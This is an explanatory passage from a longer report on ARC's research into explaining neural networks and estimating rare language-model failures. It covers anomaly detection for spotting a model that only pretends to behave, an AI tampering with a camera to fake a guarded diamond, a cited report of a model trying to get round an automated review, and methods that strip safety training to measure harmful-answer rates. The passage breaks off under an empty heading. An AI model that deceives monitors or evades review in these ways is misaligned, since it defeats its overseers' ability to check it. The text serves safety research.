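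Hilton has publicly challenged others to match the accuracy of sampling on this network with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, a method has to work on average over many versions of the network with noise added to the weights. Hilton says success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks would be a major breakthrough. Cumulant propagation already beats sampling on untrained networks hundreds of times larger, so the difficulty comes from what training adds.

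### Facts that the weights do not explain

AlgZoo networks learn tasks with exact mathematical definitions, so in principle their weights and the task definition contain everything needed to explain their behavior. A language model's behavior also depends on facts about the world. It continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people write that, and nothing in its weights explains why they do. A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 later argued that facts like this might make ARC's whole plan fail.

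An explanation has to take some facts as given, and it is hard to decide which. If it takes too many, they might include "the model behaves well when asked to" as one more fact about the data, which could conceal that the model is only pretending. But taking too few could waste effort in the search for an explanation. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A program that looked for the deepest explanation might try to rediscover Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to deception. The former researcher knew of no good way to divide the effort.

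A researcher at ARC replied in 2026 that the group now lets an explanation take facts about the data as given but requires it to account for everything the network computes from them. ARC had previously considered treating some logical facts as given too, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now expects a good explanation to predict from the weights how much losing a queen lowers a chess model's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than playing out the games. The estimator would work out unimportant details when it runs, so the explanation would not need to include them.

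On this view, a method that prefers simple starting facts would have no reason to accept "the model behaves well when asked to", which is about as complicated as the model. The former researcher had already objected that training also favours simple solutions, and that this does not necessarily prevent scheming. An explanation must cover a hidden plan even if the plan doesn't affect the model's performance in training, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect it either.

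Models that use outside tools raise a related problem. If a model gets good results by running code or asking people for help, an explanation of its success has to include facts about computers and people. ARC would learn these facts from data, much as the model does. But explanations of competent agents often rely on their goals. For example, we expect a shop to have food because its staff want to stock the shelves. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and a camera shows the diamond in place. We could explain the picture by saying that the system is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond, but that explanation works equally well whether the system protected the diamond or tampered with the camera.

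ARC plans to build the explanation during training, so a company that keeps adapting a model it trained years ago may have no record to start from. The former researcher understood ARC to think that this could make the plan unworkable, and that the company might have to train a new model from scratch.

The former researcher put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, and reported that people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent. ARC's 2026 reply makes the plan more definite but more demanding, because it rules out treating any computation as unexplainable. ARC has postponed testing its approach to facts about the world until it can explain networks that do not need such facts. The 432-parameter network is one of these, and they are supposed to be easier to explain, but it remains unexplained. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director calls the work an ambitious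 bet and makes finding such explanations the main task for the next six months.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC has also proposed using explanations to judge individual outputs, a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would first find an explanation of why a model's outputs usually look good. When a new output looks good, a program would check whether the same explanation accounts for it, and flag the output if not. In the diamond example, the usual explanation of the picture depends on a real diamond being in front of the camera. If the system put a photograph there instead, the picture would look the same but the explanation would no longer apply.

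The method could also flag a correct answer. Suppose a network that finds the largest number gives most of its attention to a smaller one, and another part of the network happens to produce the right output. An accuracy test would count this as a success, but an anomaly detector should flag it, because the network did not get the answer by attending to the largest number and copying it.

Wu's estimator could not be tested in this way, because an anomaly detection experiment would require applying its explanation to a single input. The estimator explains an average over all inputs, and Wu left open what it would mean to apply that explanation to just one. A detector that flags every unfamiliar mechanism would also raise false alarms, since a model may handle a new kind of request safely by a method it has not used before.

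An account of the group's current plan by an Alignment Research Center researcher lists anomaly detection as optional.

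## Rare outputs of language models: assumptions about tails put to the test

Nobody understands a trained language model well enough to work out its rare failures from its weights. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested cruder methods on outputs that were too rare for ordinary testing, but whose true probabilities they could measure with a great deal of computation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents the work as ARC's first empirical paper and as a possible way to limit worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment.

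A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so the output depended only on the input. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would come out on top for random inputs. The test had four parts:

- The models were three small transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.
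- The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and fragments of Python code ending in a colon. Each distribution drew its tokens independently.
- The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton measured these by running the models on 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion.
- Each method could use only about 2¹⁶ runs of the model, or 65,536.

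Plain sampling is nearly useless with only 65,536 runs, because an output with probability 10⁻⁷ will not appear in any of them more than 99 per cent of the time.

### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the rare output common, then scales the results down to compensate. Suppose a failure has probability one in a million, and the altered distribution makes every failing input 500,000 times as likely, so that half the runs fail. Each failure then counts as 1/500,000, and the average over all runs is 1/2 × 1/500,000, or one in a million.

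This average is correct in the long run if the altered distribution can produce every failing input, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of the failures arise in a second way that the altered distribution almost never produces. Nearly every estimate will then be about one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate. The error does not show in the results, because the failures that do turn up all have similar weights.

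Wu and Hilton tried two ways of altering the distribution. One draws each token separately and favours tokens that should raise the target's logit, judging by the model's gradients. The other starts from one input and changes it step by step, tending to keep changes that raise the target's logit.

### Extrapolating from activations

Activation extrapolation uses the activations, the internal values that the network computes, on a sample of ordinary inputs. It does not require finding any input that produces the target. The simplest version records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, fits a Gaussian distribution to these shortfalls, and calculates the probability that the shortfall disappears.

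A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works in three steps:

- Record the final activations on n random inputs and whiten them, which means transforming them so that their components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
- Split each result into two parts. One is its component in a direction that favours the target token, and the other is everything else.
- Combine every first part with every second part, and find the fraction of the n² combinations in which the target has the highest logit.

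With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of runs used to compute the reference values. But the combinations are representative only if the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling tended to do better than activation extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it could suggest new ways to make a model safer. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers train against the bad inputs they have found.

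### What happens six standard deviations out

Fitting a distribution to ordinary cases reveals little about rare ones. The table compares a Gaussian with a Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Probability of exceeding this, Gaussian | Probability of exceeding this, Student-t | Ratio |
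|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.145 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0247 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00366 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.00060 | 19 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 27,000 |

The curves nearly agree within two standard deviations of the mean, where about 95 per cent of the values lie. At six standard deviations they differ by a factor of 27,000, which is more than the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities in Wu and Hilton's test.

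A sample of 65,536 would distinguish these two curves, since it would contain about 39 values beyond four standard deviations if drawn from the heavier-tailed curve and about two if drawn from the other. But it would not rule out every heavy tail. Suppose one value in a million comes from a second Gaussian that is six times as wide. The probability of exceeding 6 is then 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, about 160 times the original figure. The sample would have only a 6 per cent chance of containing a value from the wider curve.

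Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that language model activations have heavy tails and extreme outliers, which can survive whitening. When they tuned a new method on the same models, replacing a Student-t distribution with a Gaussian typically made the method's loss about five times higher.

The independence assumption in QLD causes a separate error, because whitening removes correlation but not other kinds of dependence. Suppose that on 99 per cent of inputs the target token scores 0 and its best rival scores 5. On the other 1 per cent, the rival scores 12 and the target scores 10 or −10 with equal probability. The two scores are uncorrelated, and the target never wins. But QLD would recombine them as if they were independent, sometimes pairing a target score of 10 with a rival score of 5, and so estimate the target's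 chance of winning at about one in 200.

In this example an unusual input raises both scores together, and recombination breaks that link. Other kinds of dependence would make the estimate too low. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimated on Wu and Hilton's models, especially for the rarest tokens.

### How the scoring rule affects the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the loss is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety work, where underestimates are usually the worse error, but an estimate of zero has infinite loss.

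The importance-sampling methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens because their searches found no input that produced the token. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates, replacing each estimate x with axᶜ + b, and chose a, b and c using the known probabilities of other tokens. An estimate of zero became b, a sensible small number that came from this fitting rather than from the method itself. Someone testing a real model would not know those probabilities.

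Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. By this measure, QLD was the strongest of the earlier methods. They compared it with their own method, which draws activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes slightly changed copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps half in each round, 30 rounds are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

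The new method was more accurate when the loss function penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, although the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model under one such function. QLD did better when the loss function penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. This bias is useful in a cautious safety test, but it may not persist in another model.

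The new method still relies on difficult assumptions. It treats the coordinates of the whitened activations as independent, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs to a fitted distribution with the wrong tail. The method may also count activations that no actual text could produce. The reference values are themselves uncertain for very small probabilities, since an output with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

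### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A chatbot usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The paper measures this probability for a few hundred requests and uses the results to forecast the highest value among tens of thousands.

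Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three shapes, and they assume it is the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating the score to the logarithm of how rare a request with such a score is.

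For example, suppose the top request in 100 has p = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, and the top request in 1,000 has p = e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Ten times as many requests has multiplied the exponent by 0.8. If that continues, the exponent for the top request in 100,000 will be −8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −5.12, and p will be about 0.006. That is about 18 times the value for the top request in 1,000, though no one has tested such a request.

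Jones and colleagues tested this method on then-current Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They compared the method, which uses only the ten highest scores, with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores.

| What they forecast | Average error of the Gumbel method, in powers of ten | Average error of the normal fit, in powers of ten |
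|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

More data made the normal fit worse at forecasting the share of dangerous requests. Its average error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 requests, while the Gumbel method's error fell from 0.84 to 0.76. The normal fit depends mainly on ordinary requests, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

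The Gumbel forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 per cent were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the normal fit.

In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. In cases where no test request had an elicitation probability above a half but a later request did, the method correctly forecast a value above a half 75 per cent of the time.

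The largest simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a real one may involve billions of requests. Like the bound from clean tests, the forecast holds only for requests similar to those tested. If the test set lacks a dangerous kind of request, the ten highest scores provide no information about it.

This is inductive evidence in Christiano and colleagues' sense, because the forecast depends on observed behaviour and an assumption about how its tail continues. The assumption would be the same for any model with the same ten scores, whatever its weights. Activation extrapolation is partly deductive, because it uses the model's final calculation to work out which activations produce the target, but it still estimates from samples how the activations vary. Cumulant propagation can calculate that variation from the weights for wide random networks, but nobody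 has a comparable method for trained language models.

### Making chat models less safe to measure their safety

Several groups extended importance sampling to larger models in 2026. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse. They then sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. They tested five open chat models on 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the safety training.

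When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each of the same requests, it responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent of the requests. Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 answers generally agreed with the counts from 10,000.

Some of the estimates are far too small to check with such a count. For one question, Angell and colleagues put the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹². The most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. Even if the first estimate is correct, it is almost no guide to the risk from users who ask the same thing in their own words.

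Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate instead of reweighting. They create a series of increasingly unsafe models, measure the failure rate where failures are common, and extend the trend back to the original model. The trend is roughly linear on a logarithmic scale when the failure rate is below a half, but they say this is an empirical finding that may not hold in other settings.

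Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, reduced the measurements to one. They take a model before and after safety training and reverse the change in its token probabilities, continuing past the original model until failures are frequent. They count the failures there and use the token probabilities of the failing answers to calculate how fast the failure rate is changing, which gives both a point on the line and its slope.

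Suppose 12 per cent of answers fail at a point 5.5 steps from the safe model, and the rate falls fivefold with each step towards the safe model. One step is the size of the change that safety training made. The estimated failure rate for the safe model is then 0.12/5^5.5, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the slope is wrong by 10 per cent, the estimate changes by a factor of 2.4, and any bend in the line would add to the error.

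Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. Importance sampling also worked well on short expressions, where failures take only one form. On longer functions, the unsafe version sometimes failed in different ways from the safe one. In one of these cases, both importance-sampling estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60, while the straight-line estimate was 31 per cent too high. In another, one of the importance-sampling estimates was too high by a factor of 11 because a single rare failure dominated it.

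The straight line also made large errors, too low by a factor of eight in one case and too high by a factor of five in another. It was most accurate when the unsafe sample lacked some of the failing programs that the safe model wrote, while importance sampling was most accurate when the sample contained nearly all of them. But Reichherzer and colleagues could measure what share the sample contained only by counting the safe model's failures directly, which both methods are meant to avoid.

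### Checking estimates against known answers

The best-checked estimates of very low probabilities are for much simpler events than harmful answers. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues mostly estimated the probability that a given token appears anywhere in a model's output. They trained a copy of the model to produce the token more often, penalizing it for departing too far from the original, and then used the copy for importance sampling.

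Researchers can check the probability that a rare token appears in a model's output without waiting for it to appear, because the model calculates the probability of every possible token at each position. Adding up the target token's probabilities at each position until it first appears, and averaging the sums over many runs, gives exactly the probability that it appears at all. For instance, if the token has probability 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at each of 50 positions, a single run gives the total of 10⁻⁹, even though the token will almost certainly not appear.

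This gave Yang and colleagues reference values with a standard error of around 1 per cent even for the rarest events. For GPT-2 Small and events rarer than 10⁻⁷, each estimate used 128 samples after training. On average over the events, the error was at most a factor of about 16 (1.2 powers of ten) in 95 per cent of repetitions. The method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy.

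| Work | Models | Lowest probability checked | How they knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel Wu and Hilton | Transformers with 1 to 4 layers | About 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion runs |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open chat models | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 answers per request |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 10⁻⁵ | Direct counts with at least five failures |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion weights) | About 10⁻⁹ | Sums of token probabilities |

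Other methods have less support at very low probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edit a text and accept or reject each change, steering it towards unusual scores on some measure such as readability. When Yang and colleagues applied this approach to their own events, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered one, and devote more computation to partly written answers whose internal activations suggest that the rare event is becoming more likely. They report better efficiency than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

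Success with single tokens may not carry over to failures such as an AI agent deleting a company's data. To train the altered copy, Yang and colleagues need a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. A token's own probability is almost ideal for this, but a signal for data deletion would have to reflect every way the deletion might happen. If the signal leaves one out, the copy may rarely delete data that way. Yang and colleagues warn that this could happen even when the weights among the failures they observe are consistent.

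Developers of the most advanced models still rely largely on counting how often a behaviour appears in samples. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which says the model tried to get round an automatic review in 0.0 per cent of samples. A result of 0.0 per cent sets only an upper limit on the true rate, but counting requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10 per cent this way would take around 10¹¹ runs.

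## Hash functions and hidden structure: when someone chose the object or the argument

Cryptographers design some functions to behave as randomly as possible, and they assume that attackers will search for any way those functions fall short. The primes, by contrast, have no designer, and nobody built the networks in the preceding sections to mislead an estimator.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 of them. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input gives an output of all zeros. Nobody can try all 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so they presume independence in three places:

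- Inside the function, each operation's inputs are independent. Almost every intermediate value is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so is each output bit.
- The 256 output bits are independent of one another, so any given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.
- Different inputs produce independent outputs. The probability that none of them produces all zeros is then 1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶ multiplied by itself 2²⁵⁶ times, which is almost exactly 1/e.

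The estimated probability that such an input exists is therefore 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

SHA-256 is a fixed function, so the input either exists or doesn't, and a hidden rule could determine which. For example, if these inputs all had different outputs, they would produce all 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, including all zeros. If some output bit were always 1, no input could give all zeros. Ordinary evidence barely changes the estimate. Testing one input and finding some other output lowers it by about 0.37 × 2⁻²⁵⁶. Christiano and colleagues say that an argument for changing it by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes.

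The estimate is this stable because designers worked to make it so. Christiano and colleagues say that a simple function usually has a lot of structure, and that people who just pick something random-looking rarely get a function fit for cryptography. Careful design can fail too. If SHA-1, an older function with 160-bit outputs, behaved randomly, finding two inputs with the same output would take about 2⁸⁰ evaluations. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google found such a pair with the equivalent of about 2⁶³ evaluations, roughly 100,000 times fewer.

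### The random oracle assumption

Much of practical cryptography relies on a broader version of the same presumption. A random oracle is an imaginary public function that gives a fresh random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input recurs. Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure if everyone, including attackers, can consult a random oracle, and then build the scheme with a real hash function such as SHA-256. The proof is rigorous, but replacing the oracle with a real hash function is a heuristic step, like the step from Cramér's random set to the primes.

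In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function. The schemes exploit the fact that a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, has a program that someone can write down.

Suppose a text passes a test if it is a program that outputs the text's hash when run on its own text. If the hash comes from a random oracle with 256-bit outputs, any particular text passes with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, so in practice nobody will find one that passes. With a real hash function, the text of the function's own program always passes. A scheme that drops its protection whenever a text passes the test is therefore secure with the oracle but insecure with any real hash function.

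A better hash function wouldn't help, because the same reasoning applies to every function a computer can evaluate. But no sensible designer would include such a test, so for more than 25 years cryptographers could regard failures like this as artificial.

Work on the Fiat–Shamir method, which dates from 1986, has made that harder. In an interactive proof, a prover commits to some statements, a verifier replies with random challenges, and the prover answers them. A prover who can't predict the challenges can rarely convince the verifier of a false statement. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction by computing each challenge as a hash of the prover's messages so far. This is safe with a random oracle, and the known counterexamples with real hash functions used protocols that researchers had designed to fail.

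In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a failure in a standard protocol, used in practice, for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. For every choice of hash function, there is a program for which the protocol accepts a proof of a false result. The presumption of independence fails because someone can choose the program knowing the hash function, so the challenges the hash function generates are no longer independent of the claim being tested.

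Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that every program has a version with exactly the same outputs for which the method accepts a false result. Any guarantee would therefore have to depend on the program's code, and testing outputs would never distinguish the two versions. They also describe failures for programs chosen without regard to the hash function, though these failures are less practical or need further assumptions.

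Cryptographers still rely on the random oracle assumption, and it has worked well where people designed the protocol and the hash function separately. Failures like those of 1998 and 2025 arise when someone designs one part of a system around another.

### True facts chosen from one side

An adversary can also leave the object alone and choose the arguments about it. A proof brings us closer to the truth whoever supplies it, but a collection of true heuristic arguments need not. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the infinite sum

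X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no visible pattern and s lies between ½ and 1. Take s = 2/3. If the signs behave like coin tosses, the sum has mean 0 and variance 3.6, so X is probably within a few units of 0. An argument here is just the calculation of one sign. The estimator adds up the terms whose signs it knows and counts the rest as 0.

Suppose someone calculates the signs up to x = 1,000 and reports only those that are +1. The 500 or so reports are all true, but they raise the estimate to about 14, more than seven standard deviations from 0. Reporting the positive signs up to a million raises it to about 149. The reporter can make the estimate as high as they like, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and can lower it just as much by reporting negative signs instead.

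Selective reporting can push the estimate of a finite sum only so far, but that limit can be far from the true total. If a million terms of size 0.001 have random signs, their total is typically about 1. Someone who reports only the positive terms can raise the estimate to about 500, and the estimate will not settle until the estimator has seen a large share of all the terms.

Inviting an opponent to argue the other side doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is still 0. Two debaters take turns reporting one value each, starting from the smallest x. The debater who wants a high estimate reports 2s, and the opponent reports −1s. The −1s are twice as common, so the opponent finds them at values of x about half as large, where terms get 2ˢ, or about 1.59, times the weight. This isn't enough to offset the 2s, which are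 twice the size of the −1s. After a thousand reports from each side the estimate is about 5.5, and after a million it is about 59, although the standard deviation of X is only 2.7.

Knowing that the quantity has limits doesn't help much either. Christiano and colleagues cut off the running sum at −1 and 1 and ask about its long-run value. Reporting negative terms that add up to −100 makes the estimator about 99 per cent sure that the answer is −1, because the remaining terms are very unlikely to make up the difference. Reporting enough positive terms then makes it equally sure of 1, and the reporter can keep switching the estimate back and forth forever. A failure probability must lie between 0 and 1, but those limits alone would not protect an estimate of it.

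The estimator goes wrong because it ignores how people selected the reports. A listener who knew that someone had reported every +1 among the first 1,000 terms could infer that the remaining signs are all −1 and calculate those terms exactly. Christiano and colleagues accept that an estimator that sees only the arguments cannot do this. They regard its output as reasonable if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they suspect that only badly behaved quantities allow such extreme manipulation. If ordinary quantities allowed it too, they say, that would call the whole project of formalizing heuristic arguments into question.

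A company that wants to release a model has a motive to look for arguments that lower the model's estimated failure rate. Anyone judging the estimate would need to know which other arguments the company tried.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

An estimator can account for a hidden rule only if someone can write the rule down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, there ought to be an explanation. Eric Neyman gave a precise version of the principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

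It concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence to explain, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffled all the strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1/2ⁿ probability of giving an output ending in n zeros. We would expect about 2ⁿ such outputs, and the probability of getting none would be about exp(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, we would expect 1,024 such outputs from about a million inputs, and the probability of getting none would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

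Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the n zeros into n ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with P has some such reason. More exactly, it says that there is a verifier, a program that reads a circuit and a piece of text called the advice. The verifier's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, and it meets two conditions:

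- For every circuit that has P, there is some advice that makes the verifier accept, and the length of this advice also grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

Neyman suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates, shuffling the wires between layers, and picking each gate from the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits.

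Earlier versions were poor tests of the idea. In one, the task was to explain why an ordinary circuit always outputs 1. But deep random circuits of this kind mostly give the same output for every input, so this isn't surprising. A verifier could also ignore the advice and run the circuit on a few sample inputs. In the current version, sampling doesn't help when n is large, because even a typical circuit produces a match for only one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs.

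The verifier's task is easier than checking a proof, because it may accept some circuits that lack P. If it had to reject all of them, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false.

Some wrong acceptances are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of those 2n bits matter, and each gives a match with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the chance of no match is about 1/e, as in the SHA-256 calculation. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P. If nothing distinguishes these circuits from the ones that lack P, it will accept those too, and about 63 per cent of the circuits of this kind that it accepts will lack P.

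Acceptance is therefore evidence for P but far from a guarantee. For a random circuit, it multiplies the odds of P by at least about 100, but P remains extremely unlikely if the odds start near one in 10⁴⁴⁵. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* gives a proof that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

The weaker form applies the 99 per cent requirement only to random circuits where P does not hold. Hilton thinks the two forms are very likely equivalent, because P should be extremely rare among random circuits. Hilton says that if P turned out to be common, it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

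Hilton also limits which coincidences need a reason. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, so the principle implies an explanation only when such coincidences happen much more often than that. Surprise accounting counts an explanation's own details against it for a similar reason.

The conjecture dates from 2023. A forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* adds that ARC's belief in its overall agenda rests partly on the conjecture, although the group had not worked on it directly for some time. If the conjecture is false, ARC may stop believing that neural networks have the kind of explanation it wants. A proof is unlikely. Neyman expects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot rule out a circuit that has P by luck.

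### Random neural networks in place of circuits

Because reversible circuits differ greatly from neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a random neural network behaves like a random function. In wide networks with suitably scaled weights, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent as depth increases if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and its average output is 0 when its input follows a standard normal distribution.

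The tanh function meets this condition. ReLU does not, because it is never negative and averages 0.399, but subtracting 0.399 from it solves the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson give a formula for how the correlation between a network's responses to two inputs changes from one layer to the next. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, it gives these values:

| Further layers | ReLU | ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
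| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 |

In a very deep ReLU network, almost all inputs of the same size get nearly the same output, so agreement among the outputs would need no special explanation.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and say they are agnostic about whether it is true. The property to explain is that no input of +1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As stated, though, this property isn't rare. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 1/2ⁿ. If the outputs for different inputs are independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property, and no verifier could accept all of these and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. Asking about only half of the outputs would make the property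 rare, since we would then expect about 2^(n/2) matching inputs instead of one.

The random model is also less well supported for networks than for circuits. Earlier work proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence. Dunbar and Aaronson's result relies on an approximation from physics and establishes only polynomially small dependence, and they say a stronger result may require exponentially wide networks. A probability like exp(−2ⁿ) involves all the inputs at once, so even slight dependences could change it enormously.

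### Whether logic and statistics form one system

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC in 2024 left convinced that the group was trying to merge two separate subjects: logic, which establishes what follows from a definition, and statistics, which models what we don't know. Simple patterns such as independence appear in both subjects, but the mathematician saw no reason to expect one theory to cover both.

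For example, 1/12 of whole numbers are divisible by both 4 and 6, but treating the two properties as independent gives 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24. Tao's advanced rule accounts for the difference. Multiples of 4 and of 6 are all even, and among even numbers the two properties are independent, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, so the fraction is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12. But proving this independence amounts to proving that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12, which already gives the answer. A claim that two parts of a circuit are independent is likewise an ordinary mathematical claim, which someone must prove or assume.

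The critic partly recanted in 2025, after Scott Aaronson explained the role of the no-coincidence principle. A complete account of why circuits have surprising properties needs both theorems and statistical arguments. Suppose one part of a circuit outputs 1 only if it finds an exception to the Riemann hypothesis within some range, and another part scrambles an input into 100 random-looking bits. The first part always outputs 0, for a reason that is now a theorem. The reason not to expect 100 zeros from the second part is statistical, since the chance is 1/2¹⁰⁰. One circuit can contain both parts, so a language for explaining circuits has to accommodate both kinds of reason.

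Christiano and colleagues describe a claim that may be true only for a statistical reason. Their function f assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number with no structure at all, and the claim is that for every N above 100, more than 1 per cent of the first N values are 1s. If the values were coin tosses, the claim would have about a 4 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of failing. They think a proof would have to use some special structure in f, so for a structureless f the claim would be true but unprovable.

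The critic still thinks that heuristic arguments will not avoid the limits that logic and cryptography impose, and recommended studying particular systems instead of looking for a universal language. ARC's later work does this for one well-defined family of systems, wide random networks. It does not answer the original objection, which was to a general system for weighing arguments on any subject.

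### Reasons that nobody can find

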